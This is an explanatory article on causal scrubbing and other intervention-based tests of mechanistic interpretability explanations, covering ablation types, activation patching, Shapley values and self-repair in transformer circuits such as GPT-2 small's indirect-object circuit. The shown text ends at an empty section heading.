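# Causal scrubbing and related tests of explanations of neural networks

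## What an explanation of a neural network claims, and how it can be tested

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a neural network. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing*, posted in December 2022. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal computations of trained networks produce their behavior. For example, an explanation might be that one set of components finds a name that occurs twice and a second set copies the other name into the answer. Such an explanation can fit every example its author looked at and still be wrong about the network. Causal scrubbing and related tests check the explanation by changing values inside the network and measuring the effect on the output.

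### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that define its computations, to lower the loss. For a language model, the loss at one position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred.

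Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers known as its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described these parts as users of one shared channel, the residual stream. Each part takes the vector currently in the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After two layers the stream therefore holds a plain sum:

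h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

Here h₀ is the embedding, a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the two attention parts, and m₁ and m₂ are the outputs of the two MLPs. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The model turns the final sum into one score per token, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one term and then run the later layers as usual.

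The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own term to the stream. A head moves information from one position in the text to another. At every position, it computes three vectors from the stream, called the query, key and value. To calculate how much information position 9 receives from position 4, the head takes the dot product of the query at 9 and the key at 4 and divides it by the square root of the vectors' dimension. It does the same for every position that 9 can receive information from, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The output at position 9 is the weighted average of the values, multiplied by another matrix.

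An MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions.

An activation is the value that a part of the network, such as a neuron, a head or a whole layer, computes on a particular input. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that their activations can stand for more than one thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. A network can also spread a single variable over many neurons.

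### Computational graphs and circuits

To say exactly which part of a network does what, researchers represent the network as a computational graph. Its nodes are computations, and an edge from one node to another means that the second takes the first's output as an input. The same network has many such graphs. For example, an attention layer can be a single node, or each head can be a separate node, since the heads' outputs add up. Every head adds its output to the residual stream, and every head in a later layer takes its input from that stream, so the graph is dense. GPT-2 small, a heavily studied language model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 9,504 connections between heads in different layers, not counting the MLPs.

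A circuit is a subset of these parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out a behaviour. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat the full graph as a causal graph, in which each part is a possible intermediate cause between input and output. Searching for a circuit then means looking for the few intermediate causes that account for the behaviour.

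### Two behaviours: induction and indirect object identification

Much of the work on testing explanations uses the same two behaviours. One is induction, in which the model completes a repeated pattern. If the text has contained A followed by B, and A appears again, the model predicts B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the model raises the probability of "sat". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested for induction with repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

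In small models the mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position holding B also records that the previous token was A. When A appears again, a head in the later layer, called the induction head, forms a query from it, finds the matching key at B's position, and copies B towards the output. Because the induction head depends on the earlier head, induction heads do not occur in models with a single layer.

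The other behaviour is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this behaviour in GPT-2 small, using sentences they generated from 15 templates. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

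Three steps are enough to solve the task: find all the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that roughly follows these steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the name that still receives attention.

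### Reading a value and changing it

One way to find out what a part of the network represents is to read its activations with a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of a network whose weights stay fixed. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies this as a main limitation of the method.

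In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed how wide the gap can be in BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on from the final activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had the model predict words from what was left. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

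| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest-answer guess) | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

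A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not reduce the model's accuracy, while removing part-of-speech information reduced it by a third. This result holds only for the last stage of the network, though earlier layers may well use phrase boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that the model had to predict, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts did lower accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

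A model can also encode information that was never useful for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When models started from random vectors instead, the tense probe reached only 60% to 63%.

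Activations can also affect a network's answer when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this mismatch and its reverse in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the parts of the image that show the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. Evidence from language models is similar, but the contrast is less stark. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, a small study of one model's true-or-false answers, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed internal features that a truth probe relied on. This changed about 10% of the answers when the model's output was also sensitive to those features, and about 6% when it was not.

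Probes remain useful for suggesting where to look, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends them for that purpose alone. Confirmation takes an intervention: the researcher sets an activation to a value that it would not otherwise have had, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the outputs. The size of the effect is the difference between two measurements on the same input:

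effect = m(part keeps its natural value) − m(part takes a substitute value)

The measure m can be the loss, a logit difference or any other score of the behaviour.

### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim an intervention can support is that a part of the network matters. To test this, a researcher ablates the part, replacing its activation so that it no longer carries its usual information, and checks whether the behaviour suffers. The replacement may be zero, an average, or an activation from another input. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single attention heads across 34 transformers. In small models, removing induction heads made the models worse at using earlier text to predict later text. Such a result does not show what the part contributes. Later layers may depend only on the average level of its output, so deleting the part can harm performance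 even if it carries no information about the task.

The claim that a set of parts suffices is stronger, and researchers test it by ablating everything outside the set. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside their circuit, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. However, the circuit's 26 heads suffice only with help from the MLPs, which the researchers had left in place. When they removed every MLP after the first, the model could not do the task at all. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

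Most explanations go further than either claim, because they also describe what each part computes. "This head detects repeated names" is a claim about which variable the head computes, and a circuit can pass a test of sufficiency even if all its labels are wrong. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets formal tests for six published circuits. Its criteria are that the circuit preserves the behaviour, that the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and that the circuit has no superfluous parts. These criteria concern which parts belong to the circuit, not what those parts compute.

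Testing a claim about a variable requires changing that variable while holding others fixed. Wang and colleagues did this for the heads that detect the second "John". The output of these heads might carry the name itself or the position where the name first appeared. The researchers replaced this output with the same heads' output on other sentences. When the replacement came from sentences with different names in the same positions, the logit difference barely changed. When the replacement carried a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they disrupted the next group of heads in the chain. The heads evidently pass on the name's position and very little about its identity. Ablating the heads could have shown that they matter, but not which of these two kinds of information they carry.

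### How researchers judged explanations in 2022

Few explanations received a test that specific. Researchers usually did what Redwood Research calls "ablate, then measure". They removed the parts that were important according to the explanation and checked that performance dropped, or removed the rest and checked that performance held. For instance, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had argued that a small network adds numbers in modular arithmetic using a few key frequencies. Setting those frequencies to zero raised the loss greatly, while setting random other frequencies to zero had no effect.

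Redwood Research complained that each project chose its own evidence. One team studying where GPT-2 stores facts replaced the activations of the neurons involved and observed that the model then behaved as though an edited fact were true. Olsson and colleagues offered six lines of argument, from the timing of changes during training to the plausibility of the mechanism. They rated their own evidence strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. To assess such an explanation, a reader had to understand both it and the behaviour in depth and then use judgement. This is slow and gives no common scale for comparing explanations of the same behaviour. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso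 and colleagues wrote that there had not been much research on how to assess explanations.

This complaint was somewhat unfair to one related line of research. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Atticus Geiger and others had been developing causal abstraction since 2020. This theory specifies when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one, and they had used it to test whether parts of language and vision models compute particular variables. Researchers still had to guess which part to pair with which variable, and a wrong guess could miss a structure that was there. But the complaint is still accurate for the field at large. Mueller and colleagues found in 2024 that most studies still used ad hoc evaluations, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues listed cherry-picked examples and missing baselines among the field's problems.

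Researchers lacked a procedure that gives a whole explanation, including its claims about variables, a numerical score. They use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for how closely a circuit's performance matches the full model's. Redwood Research wrote that such a procedure must answer the question "how well does this interpretation explain the phenomenon being studied?" To address this question with an intervention, researchers must make it more concrete by asking which activations they could exchange for others without harming the behaviour if the explanation were true, and how much of the behaviour remains after they exchange them.

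## Why removing one unit at a time can miss what matters

The simplest exchange changes one part of the network and leaves everything else alone. A part can matter even if removing it has little effect. The network may contain a duplicate of the part, or later parts may make up for its loss. An opposing contribution may cancel the part's own, or the part may carry only a small share of a signal spread across many units. Researchers often rank parts by the effect of removing each one and assume that a small effect means a small role, so they can miss parts that matter.

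### Duplicate mechanisms

Suppose that parts A and B form an OR gate, meaning that they do the same job and the network gives the right answer as long as at least one of them works. The network scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a researcher removes only A, B still supplies the answer and the score stays at 1, so the effect of removing A is 0. The same is true for B. Removing both lowers the score to 0, an effect of 1. The single effects add up to 0, although A and B together account for the whole behaviour.

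An AND gate works only if both of its parts, A and B, are present. Removing A lowers the output by 1, and so does removing B or removing both. The individual effects therefore add up to 2, twice the effect of removing both.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the score among the parts so that the shares add up correctly. Start with all the parts removed, put them back one at a time, and note how much the score rises when each part returns. A part's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

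φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(earlier parts and i) − v(earlier parts)]

Here v is the score when only the listed parts work. In the OR gate, A raises the score by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second. Averaging over the two orders gives A a Shapley value of 1/2, and B gets the same. In the AND gate, only the part added second raises the score, so each value is again 1/2. The Shapley value therefore gives A and B credit in both gates but does not distinguish one gate from the other.

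### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Researchers can tell the gates apart by intervening in two directions. Both experiments use a clean input, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted input, which lacks some of the information the behaviour requires. Researchers can run the network on the clean input and corrupt one part by substituting its activation from the corrupted input, or run the network on the corrupted input and restore one part's clean activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two experiments are not symmetric, because corrupting a part tests whether it is necessary, while restoring it tests whether it is sufficient.

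In an OR gate, corrupting A changes nothing because B is still clean, whereas restoring A brings the answer back. In an AND gate, corrupting A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A does nothing because B is still corrupted. The two directions agree when the contributions simply add up:

| How A and B combine | Corrupt A only | Corrupt both | Restore A only | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
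| OR: either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| AND: both necessary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sum: each adds 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Restoring a unit and corrupting it can give very different estimates of its importance in a real network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sentences from the indirect-object task, each paired with a corrupted version that contained three unrelated names. Restoring one of the name movers, the heads that copy the right name into the answer, raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Corrupting the same head lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect.

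Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine rank among the top 26 by corruption, but only one does by restoration. Restoring one of these heads alone has almost no effect, because its signal is useful only when other heads are clean too.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap between the two measurements. The limit depends on how far the change of input moves the part, how far it moves everything that bypasses the part, and how strongly the later computation curves. If the later computation is linear, the gap is zero. Similar inputs therefore make the rankings agree better. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.51 with unrelated names and 0.92 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names. But choosing similar inputs does not fully solve the problem, because with swapped names all the induction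 heads in the circuit drop out of the top 26.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used both corruption and restoration to sort the connections in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. They classed connections found only by corruption as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as sums. Then they removed one or two connections into the same node. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two sum connections did much more. Removing a single OR connection did little, but the sorting nearly guarantees this, since the OR class excludes connections that corruption finds. A more informative result, which the sorting did not guarantee, is that the OR connections into a node almost always came from heads with the same function, whereas the AND connections typically came from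 heads with different functions.

Most methods that search for circuits only corrupt connections. They may keep just one connection into each OR gate, because one is enough to preserve the behaviour. Which connection they keep can depend on the order of the search or on its random starting values. Chen and colleagues ran one such method repeatedly on the indirect-object task, setting the circuit size to 1,000 connections. On average, pairs of circuits differed by about 90 more connections when the method only corrupted connections than when it both corrupted and restored them.

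### Self-repair

A duplicate works all along. A backup, by contrast, does the job only after the main part has gone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) connects these cases to the philosophy of causation, which calls the first overdetermination and the second preemption. For an example of a backup's effect, take a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, changes in later parts must have supplied the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as this difference:

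self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Wang and colleagues came across the phenomenon while checking their indirect-object circuit for missing copies. They knocked out all the name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads that directly affected the output, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the knockout, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, one attended more to the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subject of a clause.

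Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units and so trains the network to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout is not required. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated each layer's attention or MLP output in turn, replacing it with activations from other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, but lowered it less after the ablation.

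Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, whereas Rushing and Nanda used ordinary training text. They ablated single heads in seven models, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Self-repair appeared in many later heads of every model. It was partial on average but varied greatly between tokens, and for some tokens it more than made up for the loss.

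Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the remaining contributions come out larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes everything else 2% larger. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They warn that other cases of self-repair may also be side effects of giving the network activations that never occur in normal use.

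Two later experiments suggest that the size of a disturbance does not by itself explain the compensation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in a vision model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the missing content rather than the size of the disturbance. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran a similar control on the indirect-object circuit. They removed the three name movers and looked for heads that became more important, which identified the known backups well. Removing other sets of three heads caused similar damage but did not identify the backups well.

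Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups produce the repaired behaviour. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each one separately.

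However, the label "backup" does not fit every head in the group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, for three of the four heads that resemble name movers, corruption has about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Another head fits the label better, because the effect of corrupting it rises from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are gone.

Rushing and Nanda think single ablations are still useful despite self-repair, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, and removing them has a visible effect even when the network makes up for much of the loss. That is a reasonable defence for partial repair on ordinary text. But the 5% drop in the indirect-object task shows that on a narrow set of inputs, removing even a whole group of important heads can have little effect.

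### Contributions that cancel

Suppose that an early part P adds 1 to a logit, and a later part N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If a researcher removes P, N stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The drop is small because N is no longer offsetting P's contribution, not because N has taken over P's job, although the result looks like self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often produce much of this effect. In Llama-7B, for example, they ablated one head and examined the 11,008 neurons of the last MLP. On more than 40% of the tokens, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

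Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one, and that it is opposition of this kind, already present before the ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to the value it takes for the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much a later unit contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

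E(λ) = own + γλ

A backup that switches on after a failure would contribute little until the signal was nearly gone, and then its contribution would jump. A unit that always opposes the signal has a constant negative slope, γ, so its opposition shrinks steadily as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. In the indirect-object circuit, the intervention could affect ten heads. The contributions of seven of them followed a line, and all seven opposed the signal.

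This is good evidence that much apparent repair is released opposition, but not that all of it is. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the sample does not represent the whole network. They also acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both processes in Pythia-410M, a small language model. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, the backup heads contributed more and more, while the heads that suppress copying gradually stopped opposing the answer.

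Cancellation can also make a bad circuit look good. Suppose some heads add 6 to the margin between the right and wrong answers, and others subtract 3, leaving a margin of 3. A circuit with half of the positive heads and none of the negative ones also has a margin of 3, so it matches the model's performance even though it leaves out most of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

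### A signal shared by many units

Suppose a margin of 10 is the sum of equal contributions of 0.1 from 100 neurons, none of which backs up or opposes another. Removing one neuron leaves a margin of 9.9. A researcher who measures the margin precisely enough will detect the difference, but one who counts right answers will see no change. The answer stays right even after any 99 neurons are removed, because the last one still leaves a margin of 0.1, so the neurons form an OR gate when measured by accuracy.

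The result depends just as much on the rest of the network. If other parts favour the wrong answer by 9.95, the full margin is only 0.05. Removing any one of the 100 neurons then changes the margin to −0.05 and flips the answer, so each looks indispensable. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures, such as the logit difference, when searching for parts that matter. Even with a continuous measure, an effect of 0.1 is hard to detect if the margin varies a lot between inputs.

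GPT-2 small cannot do the indirect-object task when all the MLPs after the first are removed, but it still did well when Wang and colleagues knocked out any one of them alone. These MLPs might duplicate each other, compensate for each other or each contribute a small share, and the results of the single removals are consistent with all three explanations.

### Comparing the circuit and the model under the same knockouts

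Because of these problems, Wang and colleagues wanted a circuit to do more than match the model's performance. They proposed a completeness criterion: the circuit should also respond to further damage in the way that the model does. Write M for the model, C for the circuit, and F for the average logit difference. For every subset K of the circuit's parts, the incompleteness score should be small:

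incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the OR gate example, suppose a researcher has found only A. This circuit matches the model's score of 1. If K is A, the circuit without K scores 0, but the model without K still has B and scores 1, so the incompleteness score is 1. The researcher can therefore tell that a part is missing without knowing where it is.

A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and testing them all at one per second would take just over two years. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only a sample. They removed random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same function, and subsets built by a greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the score as large as possible. The random subsets and the functional groups gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of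 up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets usually mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them.

They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its performance was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for their own circuit, so it did better on that measure. But removing random subsets and functional groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

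Chen and colleagues define completeness by how much the model's performance suffers when they remove the whole circuit. This takes one knockout instead of millions, but it doesn't show which of the missing parts were duplicates and which were backups.

Gong and colleagues reduce the computation in a different way. They start from a group of parts that the researcher already knows, such as the name movers, and measure the effect of removing each other head twice, once with that group present and once without it. The heads whose effect grows most when the group is absent are the likely backups. For 141 candidate heads, this requires only two ablated runs per head and two shared runs for comparison. Ranking heads by this growth places a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, versus 67% for the best tested method that used only the intact model.

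Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same removal effect of zero in the intact network, so no score that depends only on these quantities can tell them apart. Removing the main part first can distinguish them, because then only the backup has an effect.

Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24 when K was the set of name movers. A rival ranking reduced it further, to 0.18, but the effect of removing the heads it selected was much less similar to the effect of removing the known backups. A low incompleteness score for one subset therefore does not prove that a researcher has found the right heads. The method also works less well elsewhere, as its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with directly measured repair across four kinds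 of mechanism.

### Lesions at many sites

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they infer what a brain region does from the effects of damaging it. To see how far such inferences can go wrong, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, trained a network of 19 neurons to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. The researchers removed its neurons and connections one at a time, then in combinations.

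When single neurons were removed, two of the input neurons looked most important, and neuron 0 appeared to contribute almost nothing. Calculating Shapley values exactly would have required testing every combination of neurons, and even 19 neurons have more than 500,000, so the values were estimated from 1,000 random orders instead. Neuron 0 ranked first in these estimates. They also showed that one input neuron was harmful on average, which removing it alone had not shown.

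A Shapley value, however, averages over networks in which many other parts are missing, and most of those networks never occur in normal use. The average can show that a part deserves attention, but it does not show what the part does in the intact network. Fakhar and Hilgetag similarly say that Shapley values do not reveal mechanisms.

### When a removal exaggerates

A large effect can also mislead. Removing a loop from neuron 0 back to itself hurt the Space Invaders network more than removing any other connection. But removing neuron 0 entirely, along with the loop and its ten other connections, did no harm. Neuron 0 stands for "no action", and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, an input from another neuron drives neuron 0 so strongly that the player stops acting. Removing that input too restores the score. The loop looks vital only because removing it lets neuron 0 disrupt the rest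 of the network.

Fakhar and Hilgetag compare this to the Sprague effect, first observed in cats, in which a second brain lesion partly or completely reverses the damage from the first. They also cite a study in which Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time. Losing certain transistors stopped particular games from starting, but Jonas and Kording called the results "grossly misleading" because those transistors performed simple functions that were not specific to any game.

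Removing the indirect-object circuit can also mislead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating its 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. With the circuit intact, the other 118 heads help slightly, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. Part of the drop from removing the circuit therefore comes from the heads that remain, which weakens any test that treats a large drop as proof that the circuit is complete.

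Rushing and Nanda use the term "breakage" for cases where an attention head directly helps the right answer but later parts of the network perform worse when it is ablated. Suppose a head directly adds 0.1 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by 0.8. The extra 0.7 may come from later parts losing information they used from this head, or from a replacement activation so unusual that it disrupted parts that never needed that information. The size of the drop does not distinguish these explanations, and it can change with the activation that the researcher puts in the head's place.

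## What to put in place of a removed activation

A researcher who removes an activation has to put something in its place, because the later layers still need a value to work with. Write A(x) for the activation of part A on input x, and M(x; A = a) for the model's output when the researcher sets A to the value a. The main kinds of ablation differ in the choice of a, and so in the claim that a small effect supports:

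| Ablation | Value of a | Claim supported if the behaviour survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Deleting the part's output is harmless |
| Mean | average of A(x′) over many inputs x′ | The part's average level is enough |
| Noise | A(x) + ε, with ε random | The behaviour tolerates errors of this size in the part's value |
| Resampling | A(x′) for another input x′, drawn at random | The part carries no information about x that the behaviour needs |
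| Optimal | the constant a* that gives the lowest average loss | The rest of the network can manage without information from the part |

Resampling ablation is also called activation patching or an interchange intervention. Researchers often choose x′ to match x in all but one respect, such as the names in a sentence. Li and Janson call this version counterfactual ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

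Adding noise is the weakest of these methods because A(x) + ε still contains A(x). If a part outputs either +100 or −100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, later layers can still recover the sign, so the ablation has no effect even if the model needs the sign. Many researchers instead add the noise to the token embeddings and let it spread through the network, but the result still depends on how much they add. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used in their study of factual recall.

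### Carrying no information and being safe to delete

Redwood Research argues that the choice of ablation should follow from the claim under test. People who call a part of a network unimportant usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the behaviour. Later layers may still rely on those activations having their usual size and spread. People can't mean that the network makes no use of the activations at all, because a researcher could test that claim by replacing an activation with an enormous number, which would wreck almost any real model.

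Suppose a head's output varies between 9 and 11 for reasons unrelated to the task, and later layers have adapted to a value of about 10. Setting the output to zero shifts what they receive by about 10 and may ruin the answer, even though the head carried no useful information. Resampling instead replaces the output with the head's output on another, randomly chosen input, which is still between 9 and 11. This keeps the normal distribution of the head's activations and breaks only their link to the current input.

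### The case against zero and mean ablation

One of Redwood Research's three objections to zero and mean ablation is that they can produce unnatural activations. For example, if a part's activations are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is the centre of the circle. The part never produces that value, so training has not shaped how later layers respond to it.

Another objection is that the effect on the score can be unpredictable. Suppose one part of a network that predicts a number is irrelevant to the predictions, but holding it at its mean happens to raise every prediction by 1. If the true answer is 10, a prediction of 12 becomes 13, which increases the error and makes the part look useful, while a prediction of 8 becomes 9, which reduces the error and makes the part look harmful. Resampling avoids both mistakes because it only puts in values that the network normally handles.

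Zero and mean ablation also remove all variation in the part's output, and this can hide a part that the network uses. Imagine a network with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, that was trained with dropout. It normally computes its answer from M1 and M2. When dropout switches off M2, the network uses M3 instead and does almost as well. To put numbers on this, let M2 output +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so that its mean is 0, and suppose that the answer is wrong whenever this sign is wrong:

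| What the researcher does to M2 | What later layers use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | M1 and the correct sign from M2 | 100% |
| Sets it to zero or its mean | M1 and the backup, M3 | almost 100% |
| Resamples it | M1 and a sign from M2 that is wrong half the time | 50% |

Under zero ablation, M2 seems to do nothing because the network switches to M3. The network doesn't switch under resampling, because M2 still appears to be working, and the resulting drop in accuracy shows that the network was relying on M2.

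The example is artificial, and resampling does not prevent self-repair in general. McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair under resampling. Resampling M3 alone would also show nothing, because the network does not use M3 while M2 works. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with different replacements. Removing heads one at a time ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time with zero ablation, 69% with resampling and 75% with mean ablation. Their own method, which also removes the main heads, did so 94% to 97% of the time, whichever replacement they used. For finding backups, the choice of which parts to remove together matters much more than the choice of replacement.

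Some researchers still prefer mean ablation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI with most of their weights forced to zero, then searched for the circuits behind simple Python tasks. They replaced each activation outside a circuit with its average over the training data. They argue that unnatural activations matter only if the circuit depends on the parts that receive them, and that they should then hurt performance much more often than they help. To address the concern that averaging removes variation, they also ablated the circuits themselves and confirmed that performance collapsed.

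This is a good defence when the researcher ablates everything outside a circuit, since accidental harm then only makes the circuit look worse. But when a researcher ablates a single part to see whether it matters, accidental harm makes that part look more important than it is. The additional check can fail too. In the example above, the wrong circuit, M1 and M3, passes both tests. It performs well with M2 held at 0, and removing it ruins the network, which cannot work without M1. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. They also report that, in early experiments, it was much harder for circuits to keep working with random replacements than with averages.

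### The case against resampling

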